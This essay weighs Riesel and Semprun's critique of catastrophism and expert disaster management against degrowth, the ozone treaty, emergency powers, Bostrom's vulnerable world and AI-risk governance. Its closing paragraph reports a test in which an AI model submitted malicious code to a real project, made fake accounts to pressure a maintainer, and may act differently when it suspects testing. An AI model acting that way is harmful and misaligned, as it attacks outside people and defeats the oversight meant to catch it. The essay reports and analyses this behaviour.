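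In Section XXVIII, Riesel and Semprun add that older critics of bureaucracy studied how the state imposes rules on society, but that society now also demands rules through its campaigns and associations. They compare this with Primo Levi's "grey zone", the prisoners who helped run the Nazi camps. The comparison is grotesque, but many campaigners do spend their time asking for regulations.

Some people resist environmental rules. In November 2018 the yellow vests began blocking roads all over France because of a rise in fuel tax that the government defended on ecological grounds, and within weeks the government dropped it. That winter European schoolchildren went on strike to demand stricter climate policy, much as Riesel and Semprun would have predicted. Actual disasters also produce mixed reactions. Citton mentions the surge of voters who voted out the Spanish government after the Madrid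 bombings of 2004. Anthropologists whose work La Vie des idées surveys find that survivors combine scientific explanations with religious ones and do not simply adopt the experts' account. Whether frightened people ask for rules probably depends a good deal on who will have to pay for them.

### Latouche and degrowth

Riesel and Semprun attack Serge Latouche at greatest length, because advocates of degrowth present it as the radical alternative to sustainable development. They object to his reliance on necessity, since nobody has to want a different life for its own sake if the law of entropy and the price of oil are going to force people to consume less. They also object that the movement asks ordinary people for "voluntary simplicity" and governments for taxes, subsidies and regulations, but never dares to oppose the state. Latouche had recommended one of his books as a working tool for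 local politicians, and Riesel and Semprun conclude that his followers will soon find jobs in disaster management.

Riesel and Semprun mock Latouche's style, above all the eight verbs beginning with "re-", such as reevaluate, restructure and recycle, that are supposed to set off a "virtuous circle". They are nearly as scornful of Jean-Paul Besset, another degrowth writer, but they think he reveals more than he intends when he admits that the transition will be "terrible". In their view, Latouche's gentle transition shows that he fears the catastrophe less than a conflict in which people might win their freedom.

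Latouche apparently never answered Riesel and Semprun. The best reply from the degrowth side is a definition from the movement's first academic conference, held in Paris the same year their book came out. It describes degrowth as "offered as a social choice, not imposed as an external imperative", which rules out, at least in principle, what Riesel and Semprun complain of. Parrique (2025) quotes it in *Réponse à Serge Latouche*, during a later quarrel in which Latouche accused academic degrowth researchers of opportunism and of inventing conceptual monstrosities. Riesel and Semprun had earlier made similar accusations against him.

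Parrique, an economist at Lausanne, replies that Latouche has never properly said what degrowth is, how much of it he wants or how to bring it about. He compares Latouche to a doctor who prescribes a diet without saying how many kilos the patient should lose. Latouche often refers to French production levels of the 1960s, and Parrique calculates that returning to the 1961 level would mean a contraction of about 80 per cent. Other researchers have arrived at contractions of 22 per cent for Germany by 2033 and 50 per cent for France by 2050. Parrique starts from the cut in environmental damage that a country needs and subtracts what greater efficiency can be expected to deliver, judging by past gains. The rest has to come from producing less. He then wants to list the possible policies, from the household to the international level, and choose the most effective.

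Parrique finds the eight verbs as vague as Riesel and Semprun do, but he wants to replace them with numbers and plans. Riesel and Semprun would have recognised this as the bureaucracy of experts they described, and in this respect they foresaw where degrowth was going. But Parrique also insists on democratic planning, and he praises the Citizens' Convention for Climate, a panel of French people chosen by lot, for producing 149 proposals in six months. Riesel and Semprun leave no room for citizens who use expert figures and then decide for themselves. They were also unfair to say that Latouche took care not to offend believers in progress, since by Parrique's account Latouche's ten-point programme includes a moratorium on technological innovation.

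### Managers who cannot manage

In section XXIX Riesel and Semprun worry that they may be making their enemy look too strong. They take the point from George Orwell's 1946 essay on James Burnham, an American who had announced that managers were taking over the world. Orwell thought Burnham's fascination with power led him to assume that whoever was winning would go on winning, and to write of "processes which have barely started" as though they were finished. Riesel and Semprun admit that they run the same risk when they describe a "green bureaucracy", but say they had to exaggerate because readers would otherwise take it for mere greenwashing.

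Riesel and Semprun expect this bureaucracy to go furthest in the countries most accustomed to regulation, and even there to achieve only a "simulation of efficiency" while new harms combine in unforeseen ways. They think industrial society may take a long time to collapse, and that in the meantime its managers will stifle anyone who criticises both industry and the state. They compare such critics to the revolutionaries of the 1930s, who had to oppose fascism and Stalinism at once while the Stalinists used the fascist threat to keep them quiet. Although their preface promises to make no predictions, they predict that people who refuse to join the campaign to save the planet will be treated like deserters and saboteurs in wartime.

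Some of what Riesel and Semprun predicted has come true. In June 2023 the French government dissolved Les Soulèvements de la Terre, a movement that had fought the building of large irrigation reservoirs. Supporters of the reservoirs defended them as an adaptation to drought, and the interior minister had called some of the protesters ecoterrorists. But in November the country's highest administrative court annulled the dissolution, and the movement carried on.

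In his review, Citton called the book's thesis simple, even simplistic, but unanswerable. He enjoyed the style and thought the irony unjust to its victims. He listed the crude equations on which the argument depends, such as expertise with statism and regulation with bureaucracy. But he thought four criticisms deserved to be taken very seriously:

- Green catastrophism is often only the latest form of consumerism.
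- Many opponents of the free market put a faith in the state that prepares the way for surveillance.
- The worst of the catastrophe is in people's minds.
- Anyone who appeals to realism or expertise deserves suspicion, though not automatic condemnation.

The last point is milder and more useful than anything in the book because it allows for experts who pass the test. Calling the thesis "unanswerable" is too generous, since at least two parts of it can be tested against evidence.

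### Do emergencies enlarge the state?

In *Emergencies: on the misuse of government powers* (2022), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared how countries with different constitutions fared after natural disasters. About nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions. Where these gave the executive more advantages, more people died, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. Bjørnskov and Voigt had not expected this, and think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power. They also found that basic rights suffered more where declaring an emergency was easier.

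This is good evidence for Riesel and Semprun's suspicion, but not for their fatalism, because the damage varied with the rules. It also concerns disasters that had already struck, and gives little indication of how long the effects last. In France, some effects did last. The government declared a state of emergency after the terrorist attacks of November 2015, and the police used it to put about two dozen environmental activists under house arrest during the Paris climate conference. When the emergency ended two years later, a new law made several of its powers permanent. The pretext there was terrorism, and warnings about the climate have so far had much weaker effects of this kind. When the House of Commons declared a climate emergency in May 2019, the British government gained no new powers.

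### The ozone layer

The ozone layer is the hardest case for Riesel and Semprun, who quote Latouche's question about it as an example of compulsory agreement. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which limited the production of these gases, and they later tightened it into a ban. Every member state of the United Nations has ratified it.

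Riesel and Semprun's claim that bureaucratic management will "resolve" nothing is false for the ozone layer. Countries have phased out almost 99 per cent of the substances controlled by the Montreal Protocol. In their 2022 assessment, the scientists who advise the treaty's members expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, if countries keep to the rules. Experts did raise the alarm, and states and companies carried out the remedy, but the rules applied to a short list of chemicals and most people's lives went on as before.

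An anti-industrial critic could answer that the treaty worked because it left industrial society intact. A few companies made the gases and could sell substitutes, so nobody had to ask whether the world needed so much refrigeration and air conditioning. The main substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons, are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments had to amend the treaty to reduce them as well. Some of their successors break down into trifluoroacetic acid, which builds up in water and hardly degrades. Each repair creates more work for experts, and emissions still have to be monitored. In 2018 scientists detected new emissions of a banned gas, which they later traced largely to eastern China.

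This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the ozone treaty is a model for everything else. Fossil fuels are in almost every part of the economy, so Riesel and Semprun have a stronger case there when they say that management means managing everyone's life. But the answer doesn't defend their original argument, which was that expert management would fail and would make people submit. Expert management of the ozone layer did neither. It also preserved industrial society, but only readers who already want to be rid of that society will count this as an objection.

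### Refusal without a programme

On principle, Riesel and Semprun offer very little in place of management. In the Fifth Estate excerpts, they say that everything depends on what individuals will do and, perhaps more important, on what they will refuse to do. They expect nothing from a general will or from humanity's awareness of its common interests. They address people who already oppose mass society and might join with others against it. They end the book, in section XXX, with the thought that a few people or very small groups can, with luck and effort, have "incalculable consequences". They come closest to stating a goal in section XXV, where they speak of dismantling the present system of needs. People would then face material constraints directly, and might find the loss of industrial comforts a relief.

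Citton wondered whether leaving the city to raise sheep in Lozère was naive idiocy or the only rational choice. Miguel Amorós, a Spanish writer of the same tendency whom Autonomies quotes, denies that the book is defeatist. He says rebels still exist and have not lost their taste for freedom.

The campaign against genetically modified crops is the best evidence that small groups can have large effects. The saboteurs were few, but they helped turn French opinion against the crops. Early in 2008, a few months before the book appeared, the government banned the only modified maize grown commercially in France. Refusal by a few people therefore had large consequences, but a state regulation was needed to make them last.

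The obvious objection is that refusal cannot deal with dangers everyone shares. If some people give up spray cans or flying while the rest carry on, the ozone layer and the climate still suffer. Riesel and Semprun would say that this is the crossroads argument again, and that the managers cannot deal with such dangers either. That reply has some force on climate change, where governments have done badly, but it fails on ozone. It also doesn't address what industrial society leaves behind. For example, France shut down Superphénix, the target of the Malville demonstration, in 1998, and specialists are still dismantling it.

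## The argument applied to human extinction and AI governance

Riesel and Semprun did not write about AI risk, and they wrote very little about extinction, which they left to an apocalyptic school that they dismissed in two sentences. Their first premise, that forecasts hide a disaster that has already happened, is hard to apply to human extinction, because nobody would be left to say it had happened. Forecasters of extinction are also hard to judge, because nobody can check their forecasts against the outcome, whereas climate scientists could do so for warming. This is an equally good reason to distrust experts who put a number on the danger and people who are sure there is none.

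Some writers with a similar outlook said more about extinction. Dréan (2010), in *Contribuição para a crítica do catastrofismo*, the Portuguese version of his essay, starts from Hiroshima. He argues that the bomb first gave rulers the means to wipe out all life on Earth, and that they have held back for reasons of state. So a critic can despise fear as a political method and still believe that a technology could kill everyone.

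### Extinction Rebellion

In December 2019 the radical website Autonomies used the book to criticize Extinction Rebellion, the British climate movement founded the year before. The criticism appeared in a commentary on an essay by the French writer Annie Le Brun. Le Brun thought the Lisbon earthquake of 1755 had discredited existing theories and so freed people to imagine something else. Since Hiroshima, she thought, catastrophe has instead meant a risk that humans calculate and manage. The site added that Extinction Rebellion openly wants to control human activity under emergency conditions, and described the result in Riesel and Semprun's terms as disaster management and lasting submission.

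Autonomies went further than the book. It called technological and ecological disasters "minor events" beside this submission, and said they terrify us only because they threaten our physical existence as a species. The "only" is hard to accept, because extinction would also end any chance of refusing to submit. The criticism also doesn't fit Extinction Rebellion well. The group asked the government to declare an emergency, but it wanted a citizens' assembly, chosen by lot, to decide how to respond.

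### French critics of AI doom

Nobody writing in French, English, Spanish or Italian seems to have cited the book to argue against the governance of AI risk. But writers from related circles have made similar arguments about AI without citing it.

*À propos de l'intelligence artificielle*, dated December 2025, comes from Pièces et main d'œuvre, a Grenoble group that campaigns against new technologies. Its author, Cédric Mulet-Marquis, is a physicist who teaches in a lycée. He concentrates on what happens to people who let machines think for them, and sets aside data theft, energy use and mass surveillance, although he thinks these would be enough to condemn AI's unlimited spread. He expects people to give up their independence cheerfully, as drivers already do when they follow a GPS without thinking of choosing their own route. He does not expect a coup by computers or a singularity, the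 supposed moment when AI outstrips human control, so the lasting submission he describes would have no catastrophe to justify it.

Mulet-Marquis accuses some of those who predict extermination of an old form of manipulation by fear. He says they exaggerate or invent dangers so that everything else about AI looks harmless by contrast. He calls petitions for a moratorium a diversion, because he cannot see how a delay of one, five or ten years would solve any of the problems. Yet later in the essay he wants scientists to stop some kinds of research, at least for a time, such as experiments on dangerous viruses. His own warnings are also much like those of researchers who fear AI. He writes that a single accident in a single laboratory would guarantee a planetary disaster, and insists that he is not making up a scenario to frighten people. He also expects robots equipped with AI to be killing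 people on battlefields within five years, and asks his readers to think now, before it is too late.

Calling the danger invented breaks Riesel and Semprun's own rule against denial, since a warning can be useful to the powerful and still be true. If AI companies gain from talk of extinction, other people have a reason to check whether the warnings are true. Mulet-Marquis instead refuses to discuss what AI programs can do today or may do in twenty years, on the grounds that a technical debate shuts out everyone except the experts. He is right that parents don't need to understand neural networks to decide whether they want AI in schools. But whether an AI system could escape human control depends on what the system can do, so nobody can call that danger exaggerated without some view of the system's abilities.

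Anti-industrial writers can argue differently. Louart (2019) opens *La critique de la collapsologie*, a dossier against the collapsologists, by saying that he does not want to deny or play down the damage to life on Earth, and that he attacks the collapsologists because he takes it seriously. In the first essay he reprints, Jérémie Cravatte objects to the word "collapse" because it suggests that things fall down by themselves, when people are destroying them. Cravatte also complains that collapsologists mix irreversible changes, such as the loss of species, with reversible ones, such as the rise of fascism. Both points apply to AI. Extinction would be irreversible, but people at a company decide whether to train a more powerful model, and that decision can be reversed.

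Azaïs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, or the End of Technics*, makes a more careful case than Mulet-Marquis. He builds on Jacques Ellul, who argued from the 1950s onwards that technology had become a system with its own direction, outside political control. Azaïs's notes cite Ellul throughout, as well as Antoinette Rouvroy and Giorgio Agamben, but never Riesel and Semprun, although, like them, he takes from La Boétie the idea that servitude depends on acceptance.

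Azaïs starts with two petitions from 2023. In March, the signatories of an open letter asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models and questioned whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete, and replace us". The second petition, in May, was a one-sentence statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Azaïs points to the word "mitigating". The signatories, many of whom were building AI, treated its hostility as a risk that might arise later, not as an objection to building it. He thinks the story of a machine turning on its makers discourages a more rational criticism, that AI may enslave people or leave them with no role.

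Azaïs thinks this tale is partly marketing, but he accepts that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the technology, mean what they say. He explains the tale's effect with Ellul's remark about science fiction that people frightened by an imaginary technology find the real one reassuring because it looks nothing like the story. Azaïs concludes that moratoria, laws and alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) serve to integrate AI into society. Engineers make the systems more and more autonomous and then impose a mass of rules on them.

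Ellul's remark is a claim about psychology, and the evidence on AI goes against it. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Those who read about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects) worried more about it afterwards, but no less about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments measured concern after a brief exposure, so they cannot show whether years of such talk take up legislators' time.

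Azaïs also writes that the makers of a technology had never before spread a myth in which it threatens humanity with extinction. But some of the physicists who built the atomic bomb warned of something close to extinction soon afterwards, rightly saying that the bomb could destroy civilisation. In 1946 Robert Oppenheimer helped to draft a plan for an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines. The Soviet Union rejected the American government's version of the plan, and the authority was never created.

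Other French writers are less interested in whether the danger is real. Prévost (2024), in *Les prophètes de l'IA*, describes Silicon Valley start-ups that sell investors the end of the world, in the form of an AI so intelligent that it could save or annihilate us like a god. This may explain why investors fund them, but it doesn't settle whether such an AI would be dangerous. Frédéric Neyrat has written on the politics of catastrophe since the time of Riesel and Semprun's book. Neyrat (2016) came close to their position in describing a form of governance that blocks any politics that could act on the causes of environmental damage rather than its effects. But his book on AI, *Traumachine* (2026), moves away from them. According to Vo (2026), in *Bifurquer, malgré et contre l'IA (peut-être même avec)*, Neyrat considers neo-Luddite criticism of AI necessary but insufficient, because it sets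 up a superior humanity against the machine and forgets that humans are technical beings too. He puts some hope in a machine that could betray its own programming, which is what people worried about losing control of AI fear.

The political scientist Asma Mhalla asks Riesel and Semprun's question without denying the danger. She wrote *WHAT IF THE FUTURE DOES NOT NEED YOU ?* (2026) in September, days after a young researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning that AI might kill everyone. She says she has no idea how likely this is and suspends judgement. She sees her job as studying what fear does to a society, including the forms of power it makes desirable. Her answer differs from Riesel and Semprun's. She sets the alarm about AI beside the success of nationalist parties such as the AfD, which had just won 43.8 per cent in Saxony-Anhalt. She does not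 claim that AI makes people vote for these parties, but she thinks the alarm and the votes both reveal a fear of having no place in the world to come. If she is right, frightened people may prefer politicians who promise to bring back the past and who seldom want rule by experts.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Riesel and Semprun do not apply their political argument to human extinction themselves. In their account, a warning leaves people no choice, the people who gave it become managers, the public asks for rules, and the new management fails but silences its critics. This account can usefully be applied to *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped found the study of existential risk.

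Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make its devastation extremely likely, unless it leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot police people closely enough to stop every small group from doing something that almost everyone condemns, and no authority can make all states cooperate. People's motives also vary so much that somebody will probably want to cause such devastation. As an example, Bostrom imagines that physics had turned out differently and anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece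 of metal between two sheets of glass, in which case cities would not last long.

He considers four possible solutions: restricting technology, changing people's motives, much stronger preventive policing and effective global governance. He thinks the first two are too limited to rely on for general protection, which leaves policing and governance. To illustrate the policing, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name for a device with cameras and microphones. AI would interpret the recordings and alert human officers to anything suspicious.

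The first two steps of the argument fit this well. In their opening pages, Riesel and Semprun say that appeals to humanity are really meant for governments, or for a hypothetical "world government" that the situation will require. Bostrom says openly what they accused others of implying. They would also have objected to his first clause, "If technological development continues", which for them is the whole question. Bostrom spends little time on it because he thinks a general halt is neither practicable nor desirable.

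The rest of the critique fits Bostrom badly. He says the vulnerable world hypothesis gives us a reason to want surveillance and global governance, and that this reason is stronger the more probable the hypothesis is. He doesn't claim to know that it is true, and he admits that the same tools could permanently protect a despot from rebellion. Readers can weigh this and disagree. No government has issued freedom tags, and the public has not asked for them. Most people do carry a phone with a camera and a microphone, but they bought it for convenience, which is closer to Mulet-Marquis's cheerful submission than to submission out of fear.

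Bostrom's example also causes trouble for Riesel and Semprun, because they put their hope in small groups, which are what he fears. If a handful of people could destroy a city, individual refusal would protect nobody, and an anti-industrial critic would have to say who should stop them. The best available answer is that a society without advanced industry would never invent the technology that gives them this power. That would help only if nobody had invented it yet and every country gave up industry together.

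### Objections from inside the field

Some of the sharpest critics of Bostrom's approach study extinction themselves. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that a "techno-utopian approach" has dominated the field. This approach combines the study of extinction with the belief, which few people share, that humanity's future value depends on very advanced technology. They think it leads researchers to recommend dangerous remedies, and that governments could easily use it to treat everything as a security matter. They also object that researchers too readily assume that nobody can halt a technology or give it up. They agree with Riesel and Semprun on this last point, but they want the question studied rather than a general rejection of industry.

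Cremer wrote at the time that senior scholars had privately feared that researchers would lose their funding if they criticised leading figures. This resembles the silencing of critics that Riesel and Semprun predicted, with private donors in place of the state. But the paper came out, and people in the field discussed it widely.

Kemp had written about emergency powers in a BBC article the same year, calling governments' tendency to grab power in a crisis the "stomp reflex". Bjørnskov and Voigt's findings on natural disasters support him. Cremer and Kemp still want researchers to study catastrophe, but to separate the question of how humanity might die out from that of what kind of future would be best, to bring in people with other values, and to submit policies to democratic judgement. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a history of collapsed societies, Kemp recommends citizens' assemblies and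 a cap on personal wealth.

Riesel and Semprun, who expected nothing from a "general will", would have called such an assembly another office of disaster management. It would depend on experts for its facts, but it would separate the people who describe a danger from those who decide what to do about it. The second step of Riesel and Semprun's argument works only when the same people do both.

### When the builders give the warning

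On 30 November 2026 the heads of two leading American AI companies offered to manage a danger that they were creating. Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its filters against misuse, and would wait 14 days before using each new model for research into more capable AI. The same day OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before it passed each limit.

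This is a better example for Riesel and Semprun's argument than any they had. The climatologists of 2008 had not caused the warming, so to connect the warning with profit, Riesel and Semprun had to point to companies like Suez that sold remedies. An AI company can build the dangerous system, describe the danger, choose how to measure it and decide how long to wait. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, but outsiders cannot calculate it for a model that a company keeps to itself. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied within days, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He may well be right, but the two companies were still discussing which of their own figures should be used to limit them.

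Riesel and Semprun also described insiders who "raise the alarm" while keeping their place in the institutions. Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Amodei in 2016, had long expected the technology to develop gradually and safely. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, and was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to reduce it. That is a sensible place to work if the danger is real, but it is also how experts go from warning about a danger to managing it.

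The results so far look like the simulation of efficiency that Riesel and Semprun expected from managers. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate does not cover the other measures.

### Refusal, regulation and evidence

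Still, the argument fails in several places. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, so they at least left open the possibility of stopping. Others who give the warning do not want to take part in the management. Coxon resigned. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Bengio, who signed both petitions of 2023, told researchers to quit. Individual refusal is almost the only kind of politics Riesel and Semprun recommend, and Bengio recommended it because he believed the catastrophists' forecast.

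The November proposals also restrict companies much more than individuals. A person who uses a chatbot does not have to ration anything or report a neighbour, and will at worst wait longer for the next version. To enforce limits on every developer, governments would need to know who owns large numbers of advanced chips, and for now they could find out by inspecting data centres. Individuals might face more intrusion if training a dangerous model became cheap enough to do at home, because governments would then have to inspect homes too, which is the problem Bostrom raised.

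The American government has shown little interest in using fear of AI to control its citizens, the role Riesel and Semprun assigned to the state. Donald Trump told foreign leaders in November 2026 that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). But in October he had set up an AI task force under the director of national intelligence, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). A government can leave companies alone and still treat AI as a security matter, which is the combination Cremer and Kemp had reason to fear.

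Finally, the danger is no longer only a forecast. Mhalla cites the year's international report on AI safety, which found that existing systems lacked some of the capabilities needed to escape control, that some of these were improving quickly, and that experts disagreed deeply about what would follow. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute describes a July test in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and left it connected to the internet, and the institute says no harm resulted. The incident shows that a model will sometimes attack people outside the test, though not that AI will kill everyone. In replays, the attack rate did not fall when the testers told the model that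 its target was real. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also mentioned more often that they were in a test, so it is hard to know how they would behave if they did not think they were being tested.
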